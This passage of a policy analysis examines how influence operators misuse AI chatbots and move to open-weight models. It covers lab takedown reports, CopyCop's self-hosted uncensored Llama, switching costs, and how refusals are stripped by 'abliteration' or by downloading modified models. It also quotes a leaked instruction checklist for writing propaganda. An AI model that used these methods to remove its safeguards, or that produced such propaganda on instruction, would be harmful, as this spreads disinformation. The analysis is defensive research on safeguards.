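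Google's January 2025 analysis of Gemini misuse grouped operators mainly by country and did not give each operation a Breakout rating. Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters of the use by influence operators. Microsoft investigates operations across the internet, and in August 2024 its work on an Iranian operation called Storm-2035 helped OpenAI find the ChatGPT accounts involved. Storm-2035 was among the returning operations in OpenAI's June 2025 report.

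Low ratings don't prove that safeguards worked, because most of these operations might have failed anyway. For example, if 70 per cent of operations would stay at Category 3 or lower without safeguards on AI models, that would be about 12 out of 17, the same as in the table. The 70 per cent is hypothetical. Nobody knows the true figure, and without it the ratings can't show what the safeguards achieved.

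Some operations failed for other reasons. The Chinese police-linked unit had hundreds of staff and its own AI models, yet few of its posts drew a response. LKM's sites published thousands of articles before the ban but attracted few real readers. An earlier ban would have reduced the number of articles, but it probably wouldn't have changed how many people they persuaded.

A lab may also miss part of an operation's reach. In the UAE case, Anthropic said that a higher rating would require evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy, but it could not confirm either. Some of the most serious effects don't need a large audience, since a false dossier that influences one official could do more harm than a video with 100,000 views.

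High ratings are equally weak evidence that safeguards failed. "Dark Clark" has the highest rating in the table, but its operators mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork, so even blocking all propaganda would have left most of the operation intact.

### What happens after platforms remove an operation

Social media platforms have been removing influence operations for longer than AI labs have, and their experience suggests that a takedown can interrupt an operation for months without ending it. *Manufacturing the “Great Replacement”* (Jones and Dsouza, 2026) describes a covert campaign that paid for advertisements against Muslims, migrants and Qatar. The campaign ran in 30 countries and had 533 million recorded exposures.

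Jones (2026) reports that Meta removed the first network around mid-May 2024. Advertising returned under new names in November, about six months later, but did not return at scale until October 2025, about 17 months after the takedown. By then the campaign was also using YouTube and TikTok.

If the takedown caused that delay, it achieved far more than any published ban by an AI lab. But the campaign may have paused because the client ran out of money or was waiting for an election. Meta could also remove things that an AI lab can't, such as the Pages that carried the advertisements.

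Spamouflage, a Chinese network, has continued despite many more removals. Google calls it Dragonbridge and reported disrupting more than 50,000 instances of its activity in 2022 and more than 65,000 in 2023. In August 2023, Meta linked the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI exposed one of the network's websites in May 2024, and the Chinese user later described the same site in a status report. The posts against Takaichi in late 2025 resembled the network's earlier work, including in their use of Blogspot and Pixiv.

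These operators continued after the removals, but the removals may have kept their audience small. Each replacement account starts without followers, and the Rybar tweets showed how much followers matter. A platform that keeps removing accounts before they grow could therefore limit an operation's reach even if the operators always return.

Naming the company behind an operation allows other forms of pressure. After OpenAI and Meta exposed Stoic, an Israeli firm, in 2024, Meta banned it and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to KQED. Those steps could worry a firm with an office and contracts, but they would have little effect on a police unit in China.

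### Labs as judges of their own cases

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which operations to investigate, which to publish and how to rate them. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones, hoping to help other developers recognise similar behaviour. That is a sensible way to choose warnings, but it makes the cases a poor sample for judging how well safeguards work.

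The choice of cases also affects which countries appear. Operators in Russia, China or Iran, or working for those states, ran nine of OpenAI's ten operations in the table but only three of Anthropic's nine. The two companies may have different users, tips or priorities, and outsiders can't tell which of these explains the gap. OpenAI has published cases from elsewhere, such as Stoic, so it does not report only on America's rivals.

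Companies rarely publish totals. The 30 operations OpenAI has exposed average one a month, but that count leaves out any it banned without announcing or is still investigating. Publishing too much about detection would help operators avoid it, but a yearly count of banned operations would reveal little about how they were caught.

The ratings are also hard to compare between labs. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI (2025) put "Stop News" in Category 2, despite its YouTube views, because it saw no sign that people had shared the videos or that the media had cited them. Both ratings are defensible, but the labs probably applied different standards.

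OpenAI lowered its own rating of "Stop News" when new evidence appeared, and it warned against taking the "Dark Clark" operators' claims of success at face value. Those are good signs, but a lab has reasons to rate an operation too low or too high, because a low rating makes its product look harmless and a high one makes its investigators look important.

The conflict of interest is clearest in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The report describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to produce content about American AI. Some of it attacked data centres, and some spread a false rumour of a data leak at OpenAI. OpenAI depends on data centres and benefits if people who oppose them look like foreign agents. This was the only Category 1 operation among OpenAI's cases in the table.

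OpenAI replies that exposing covert interference by authoritarian governments is part of its mission. As PC Gamer points out, OpenAI also states repeatedly in the report that the campaign achieved almost nothing, and it does not blame China for Americans' dislike of data centres. But a headline about Chinese influence can reach many more people than that qualification, and local opponents may then have to prove they are real.

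Outsiders can check parts of these reports. Journalists contacted the Burke Institute's supposed experts, and anyone can search for a hashtag or compare a copied article with the original. Outsiders can't check the prompts, the location data or the cases a lab decided not to publish. Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 for more transparency and data sharing. Labs could start by giving independent researchers access to a random sample of closed cases, with ordinary users' details removed, and letting them assign the ratings.

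## Moving to open-weight and rival models

Several influence operations have used open-weight models or a rival lab's chatbot, but it is much harder to show that a safeguard made them switch. Operations that switched because of a safeguard presumably lost some money, time or quality, but the safeguard had no such effect on those that would have used the other model anyway.

### Telling displacement from free choice

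| Why an operator uses another model | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| A safeguard displaced them | They start using it soon after a refusal or ban, or complain about being blocked, while similar operators who met no block stay put |
| They chose it freely | They used it before meeting any block, or wanted it for its price, secrecy or local support |
| They use several models at once | They give different tasks to different models in the same period, with or without a ban |

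The most useful evidence on whether bans push operators to other models is the dates of the bans and the switches, but these are rarely public. A lab that bans someone usually doesn't know when that person first used a rival's model. Even when an operator clearly switched after a ban, the ban may not be the reason, because open-weight models improved so much in 2024 and 2025 that some operators would have adopted them anyway.

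Influence operations often use several models. "Stop News" used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video tools. The Bangladeshi operator probably took his image prompts elsewhere because Claude couldn't make pictures, rather than because a safeguard stopped him.

### CopyCop's own server

CopyCop, which some investigators call Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news sites very likely run by John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. One of his sites, DC Weekly, began rewriting articles with OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023. In May 2024, the security company Recorded Future (2024) described the network using generative AI to plagiarise mainstream media. A year later the network had probably moved to an open-weight model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that CopyCop very likely runs its own server with "uncensored"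 versions of Meta's Llama 3, which have been modified so that they no longer refuse requests.

The evidence that Dougan used a private server is good. In March 2025, a web address tied to him showed a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models. In a French television interview, he showed a script that called Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine. He also said publicly that he used an uncensored Llama model.

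The exact version is less certain. One CopyCop article included a note that put the model's knowledge cutoff at January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff that Recorded Future gives for Llama, but models' statements about their own cutoffs are often wrong. Recorded Future picked two candidates, Dolphin and Lexi, because they were the most popular uncensored versions of the right size.

At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan explained his dislike of Western models by complaining that no very good models existed for amplifying Russian news. He called for new ones trained "from the Russian perspective", and had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on.

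The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* describes a more practical motive. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that works with Russian military intelligence (the GRU), built a server for its AI tools to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block its activity. The GRU helped pay for the server, at least 100 websites and the rent on the apartment that housed the server.

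This is the strongest case for displacement among the operations described here, because the operators spent money to escape blocks. Fear of blocks probably contributed to the move, but neither Recorded Future nor the Treasury identifies a ban or refusal that came before it. The Treasury's explanation concerns web hosts, not AI labs, and Dougan complained about political slant, which a model can have without refusing anything. The GRU may also have wanted its own machine for secrecy.

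CopyCop kept expanding after the move, setting up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025 and adding Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili to its languages. Recorded Future found that CopyCop's false stories, which sympathetic influencers spread, still drew high engagement.

Recorded Future thinks the local models limit CopyCop, because removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. CopyCop published some articles with the model's remarks still attached, including a request for the operator to clarify what they wanted. However, DC Weekly had earlier published GPT-3's notes in the same way, so the mistakes may have more to do with nobody reading the articles before publication than with the switch to Llama.

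### What 2,646 French articles gave away

The most detailed study of CopyCop's text comes from Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*. They collected 2,646 French articles that 84 of the network's sites published between December 2024 and December 2025. They compared these with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from 12 sources supplied by the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France.

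The researchers first had a language model search the CopyCop articles for text that belonged to a prompt or a chatbot's reply. It found such leaks on 50 of the 84 sites:

- In 115 articles, the writing model commented on its task or its source.
- In 81, it claimed an identity, often that of an expert with more than 30 years' experience. Most of these were on one site.
- In 42, it left stray English, such as "But may be que".

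That makes 238 articles, or 9 per cent of the collection. The figure is approximate because the researchers didn't check the search against human judgements.

One leak revealed almost all of the operators' instructions. At the end of an article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the model had left a checklist of ten instructions with a note on how it had met each one. The operators had told it to extract an article, rewrite it in French, change the wording but keep the substance, and remove any mention of other media. They also told it to condemn President Macron, President Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the source raised them, and speak well of Vladimir Putin. The last instruction was not to write about anyone the source didn't mention.

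The rest of the collection fits these instructions fairly well. In an average CopyCop article, 11 per cent of sentences contained a quotation, compared with 32 per cent in the newspaper articles. Nearly 10 per cent of CopyCop's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 per cent of the newspapers'. But propaganda, whoever wrote it, would probably quote fewer people than a regional newspaper, and only one article contained the full checklist.

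Icard and colleagues then tested whether Llama had written CopyCop's articles. They used a method called RAIDAR, which relies on the idea that a language model makes fewer changes when it rewrites AI-generated text than when it rewrites a person's. They had seven models rewrite the CopyCop and newspaper articles, using seven prompts, and measured how many characters changed. If Llama had written the CopyCop articles, Llama models should have altered them less than the newspaper articles.

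| Rewriting model | Changed CopyCop's articles less than the newspapers'? |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Dolphin and Lexi (all from the Llama 3 family) | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes, with the largest gap |
| Zephyr (based on Mistral) | Yes |
| Qwen | No significant difference |
| Gemma | No, it changed them more |

The result supports Recorded Future's account without confirming it. Mistral fits at least as well as Llama, although nobody had suspected it. The difference between the two collections accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores between articles, and some of that difference may come from style instead of authorship. All seven rewriters were small open-weight models, so the test couldn't have identified ChatGPT or Claude as the source.

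The leaked text leaves little doubt that a language model wrote many of these articles. The evidence that the model was Llama still comes mostly from Dougan's own words and the traces of his server.

Investigators have the same difficulty with images. Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that imitates news organisations and sends its fakes to fact-checkers to waste their time. In 2025, the research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech linked some of its images to Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. The company offers some versions of Flux for download and others only through an online service. Investigators therefore can't tell from the link whether the company could have banned the operators, or whether another image generator had blocked them first.

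### Chinese operators and Chinese models

The user linked to Chinese police had access to open-weight models, if the user's reports are accurate. According to one monthly report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. Other reports described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing.

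The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but this doesn't show that the refusal pushed the unit to another model. The unit may already have had its local models, and there is no evidence that it used them for the task ChatGPT refused. The user also went back to ChatGPT for editing, which looks more like using several tools and losing one of them for one task than like switching models.

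GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a clearer example of free choice. Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson published a leaked archive of its internal files in *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy advertises itself as a firm that analyses public sentiment, according to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. In the files, it claims it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government.

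The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of the 399 pages by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. The pages describe a GoLaxy system called GoPro that picks out influential people, writes text for them and posts it through hundreds of fake accounts. GoLaxy had detailed profiles of 170 Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records. It also claimed to have picked out about 3,000 important Twitter users from 180,000 in Hong Kong.

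The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that GoLaxy's system uses DeepSeek to bring its fake personas to life. GoLaxy denied the allegations, and pages about its government relationships disappeared from its website after journalists asked for comment. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a more modest claim by GoLaxy itself, that DeepSeek's products had made its monitoring of public opinion more effective. At least one of the leaked reports dates from late 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released R1, so GoLaxy was in this business before it could have used that model.

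It is also unclear how much of the system works. Ohlberg writes that fully autonomous posting still seems to be mostly in testing and that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four accounts to the company. According to GoLaxy's documents, the bottleneck is creating convincing accounts without alerting the platforms, which a better language model would not solve.

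Ohlberg's account of the industry suggests why such firms would choose Chinese models even if ChatGPT had no safeguards. Since 2016, a government directive has made Chinese agencies at every level responsible for responding quickly to bad publicity. These agencies buy monitoring and commenting tools from many private and state-linked firms. GoLaxy was already selling such a system in 2009. The firms have Chinese officials as customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a domestic model that a firm can install on its own machines is the obvious choice. Such a model also helps with a shortage of staff who write foreign languages well.

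### Two groups that used ChatGPT anyway

In June 2026, OpenAI described two groups of users, probably in China, who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT although they could have used DeepSeek or Qwen without hiding anything.

The first group, "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. Its members wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans. They also had ChatGPT make comic strips about electricity prices and add text to stock images. ChatGPT refused their requests for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying.

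OpenAI called the second group "Tech and Tariffs". The group used terms typical of China's public security system, and one user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for people who flood a site with comments. The group wanted comments in English, Italian, Japanese and traditional Chinese, the script Taiwan uses. It also asked for cartoons about American trade policy that showed President Trump but not Xi Jinping.

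OpenAI could not tell why either group preferred an American model. ChatGPT may have written better colloquial English or made image editing easier. The contractor may never have set up its own model, or the staff may have liked the product. They may also have used Chinese models for other work, which OpenAI could not have seen. Accounts connected to the second group spread the false story about stolen ChatGPT data, and none of their posts appeared to contain text from OpenAI's models.

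Whatever the reason, a country block, at least one refusal and two years of published bans had not driven these operators to open-weight models. If the cost model is right, the safeguards hindered them less than switching would have. That is discouraging, but it also means that stricter safeguards could hinder these operators more before they switched.

### From ChatGPT to Claude in Kenya

The Kenyan operation shows that closed models differ little from one another. Its operator used Claude for posts praising the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Other posts claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election and attacked the politicians Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta.

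The operator chose the message, talking points and hashtags before opening Claude. Claude turned them into 50 posts with a set number of characters, and sometimes added a button to copy the whole batch. For retail clients, the same person worked as "Elkins Marketer" and put a link in every fifth post.

Anthropic found the operator's Claude account after OpenAI told it about users who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Neither company says when the Claude account opened, so the operator may have moved to Claude after the ban or used both services all along. The return shows at least that the ban hadn't made the operator give up on ChatGPT.

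Moving would have been easy in either case. The operator's template was a block of text that any chatbot could follow, so the main task was opening an account. The case of "A2Z", which OpenAI banned in 2024 and Anthropic exposed on Claude the following year, is just as ambiguous. The firm behind it may have moved to Claude because of the ban, or it may try every popular model anyway.

OpenAI's tip made the move less useful to the Kenyan operator, because the operator lost the Claude account as well. If labs regularly warned each other, a banned operator would have fewer closed models to switch to. Open-weight models would still be available, though, and the Kenyan operator's requests for 50 short posts didn't need an especially capable model.

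### What switching costs in 2026

An operator who leaves closed models needs a machine or a hosting company to run the new model, someone to set it up, and a way to deal with any loss of quality. Computing is now the smallest of these obstacles, at least for text.

In Icard and colleagues' experiment, each small model rewrote about 5,000 news articles seven times in 95.5 hours, or roughly 370 rewrites an hour, on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models. If a processor costs $2 an hour to rent, each rewrite costs about half a cent. At that rate, LKM's 8,913 articles would take 24 hours and cost $48, compared with the $735 estimated earlier for unchecked drafts from Claude. If LKM's articles took three times as long, they would still cost less than $150.

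The move would cost LKM $2,000 if a programmer needed 40 hours, as assumed earlier, or about $1,300 after subtracting the $687 saved on running costs. If LKM didn't care about quality, it would do better to leave once safeguards added more than that to its costs. At about 26,000 articles, the savings would cover the whole cost of the move, so an operation as large as CopyCop could have good reason to run its own model even if every closed model did whatever it asked.

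The table applies similar assumptions to other operators. The hours and hardware prices are guesses.

| Operator | Likely replacement | Set-up cost | Biggest remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing, as in Kenya | Another company's chatbot | 1 hour at $20: $20 | The new company may ban them too |
| Lone programmer, as in Bangladesh | Open-weight model through a hosting company's API | 8 hours at $20: $160 | Quality in Bengali |
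| Firm such as LKM | Open-weight model on a rented server | 40 hours at $50: $2,000 | Quality across 20 languages, and missed deadlines |
| State body | Open-weight model on its own server | $10,000 for the machine and 160 hours at $50: $18,000 | Finding staff to maintain it |

The state body pays the most but is affected least. Its $18,000 would be 3 per cent of the annual budget that Rybar proposed for its largest African project, and many state bodies already have suitable machines. A lone programmer spends little but may lack the skill to fix a problem, and if repairs take a week, nobody else is there to keep publishing.

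Correcting poor text in smaller languages could cost more than everything else. Suppose a quarter of LKM's articles, or 2,228, came out of an open-weight model badly enough to need 20 extra minutes of editing each. At $15 an hour, that editing would cost about $11,000, more than five times the cost of the programming. Text from larger open-weight models would need less correction, but those models need more expensive machines. The least certain part of the estimate is how much worse open-weight models are than the best closed models in languages such as Bengali or Swahili.

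CopyCop seems to have ignored the problem when it started sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, none of which Meta lists among the languages that Llama 3 supports. Clumsy text matters less to an operator who only wants a site to look busy than to one who pitches articles to real editors, as the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" operators did.

The gap is also wider for some tasks. The Malaysian platform's builders had Claude write complicated software, and the People's Mojahedin operators had it hold live conversations in another man's style. A small model that can rewrite a news story would probably do both badly. For plain propaganda, though, an open-weight model can work better because it refuses less. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, complied more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the tests by Quelle and colleagues.

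Switching was harder in 2023. In his estimates that year, Musser assumed that an operator would have to pay to adapt an open-weight model or train a new one. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) expected models to become easier to use, more reliable and cheaper to apply, but left open whether propagandists would do better to build specialized models or use general ones. CopyCop apparently took a third option and downloaded a general model that strangers had already modified for anyone to use. Most of the cost of adapting a model has therefore disappeared, though an operator still has to connect the model to its websites and accounts.

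### How complete displacement usually is

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, because a lock or a camera in one street may send burglars to the next. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved, and displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or forms that the measure didn't cover. Where the researchers could compare the amounts, the displaced crime was usually smaller than the reduction.

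Some burglars act on an easy opportunity and give up when it disappears. Some would-be propagandists may do the same, so blocked operators won't necessarily all carry on elsewhere at full strength. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI's enforcement led to a ban at Anthropic, which resembles the way a crime-prevention measure can benefit places that haven't adopted it.

The comparison with burglary probably makes AI safeguards look more effective than they are. A burglar who moves to another district has to learn its streets and risks being noticed as a stranger, while an operator can paste the same instructions into another model. People who run influence operations for a living also have a boss or client who still expects the work, so they have a reason to continue when one model blocks them. Organised fraud might be a closer comparison.

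There is no equivalent of the 26 per cent for influence operations, because nobody can count the prompts that operators send to models on their own machines, whereas criminologists can count burglaries in the next street. The cases above show that some operators used open-weight models and others kept using closed ones, but not how many gave up.

### Safeguards on models anyone can download

Meta and other developers train their open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, which works until someone modifies the model to undo that training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested models on unsafe prompts, including requests for election disinformation and instructions for committing crimes. Unmodified models complied with 19.2 per cent of these prompts on average, and modified models complied far more often.

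One way to stop a model from refusing requests is "abliteration", in which a programmer finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the model so that the pattern no longer forms. Another way is to train the model further on examples in which it always complies. Most operators do not need to do either, because they can download a model that has already been modified. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* drew on 8,608 collections of modified models. In 2026, the security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

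The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that removing refusals from the largest models may not work and often makes them perform worse. Built-in refusals might therefore lower the quality of an operator's output even after someone removes them. But an operator who wants a news article shortened doesn't need a modified model.

Developers of open-weight models could try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. That might work for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, but it would not work for propaganda, which takes the same skills as any other writing.

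Developers say little about their responsibility to the public after they release a model. According to Carrier Management (2026), Meta declined to answer questions about its responsibility for later abuse and pointed to its safety tools and developer guide. Microsoft said it assesses risks before releasing a model. These measures would not let either company stop someone like Dougan once he has the model's files.

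Hosting companies can do more. One that runs an open-weight model for its customers receives their prompts, as OpenAI does, so it can screen requests and ban people. The lone programmer in the table would face this risk. A company that only rents out a server usually sees the customer's payments and traffic but not the text. It can still act on a tip, and the Treasury's account suggests that the Moscow centre built its own machine to avoid this. The expense was small for the GRU, but a freelancer without a sponsor might have found it harder to meet.

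Hugging Face could also remove models that people have modified to comply with every request. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) objects that such models sit on widely used platforms beside legitimate tools. Removing them would inconvenience beginners, but copies would remain available elsewhere. Novelists and security researchers also have honest uses for a model that doesn't refuse. Removal also wouldn't affect ordinary models that already write propaganda on request.

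### What investigators lose when operators leave

The "Data Center Bandwagon" group used an OpenAI model to polish a report on its plans for Facebook. The report described creating backup accounts and keeping their activity separate so that the platform wouldn't connect them. Meta could use such details to look for the accounts. No American company would have seen the report if the group had polished it with a local copy of Qwen.

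Investigators lose the most information when state bodies leave closed models, because they learn the most from those bodies' documents, as they did from the Chinese police reports. State bodies can also leave most easily. A lone operator has less to reveal and is more likely to stay.

CopyCop shows that outsiders can still learn a lot about an operation that runs its own model. Recorded Future traced its sites through shared servers, domains registered in batches and at least 43 throwaway email addresses. Remarks the model left in the articles revealed how the operators instructed it. All of the sites that Icard and colleagues collected have since shut down, although the researchers don't say who closed them. But CopyCop was unusually careless, and its manager showed his software on television. A disciplined team that read its articles before publishing them would give investigators much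 less evidence.

A lab can sometimes still observe operators after banning them, since those behind "Stop News" and the Kenyan posts returned to ChatGPT and exposed their activity again.

Labs and hosting companies could recover some of the lost visibility by sharing the traces that operators leave behind. For example, any company that runs models for customers could search for the distinctive instructions in CopyCop's ten-point checklist. This could detect a copycat using a commercial host, though it wouldn't reach Dougan's own server.
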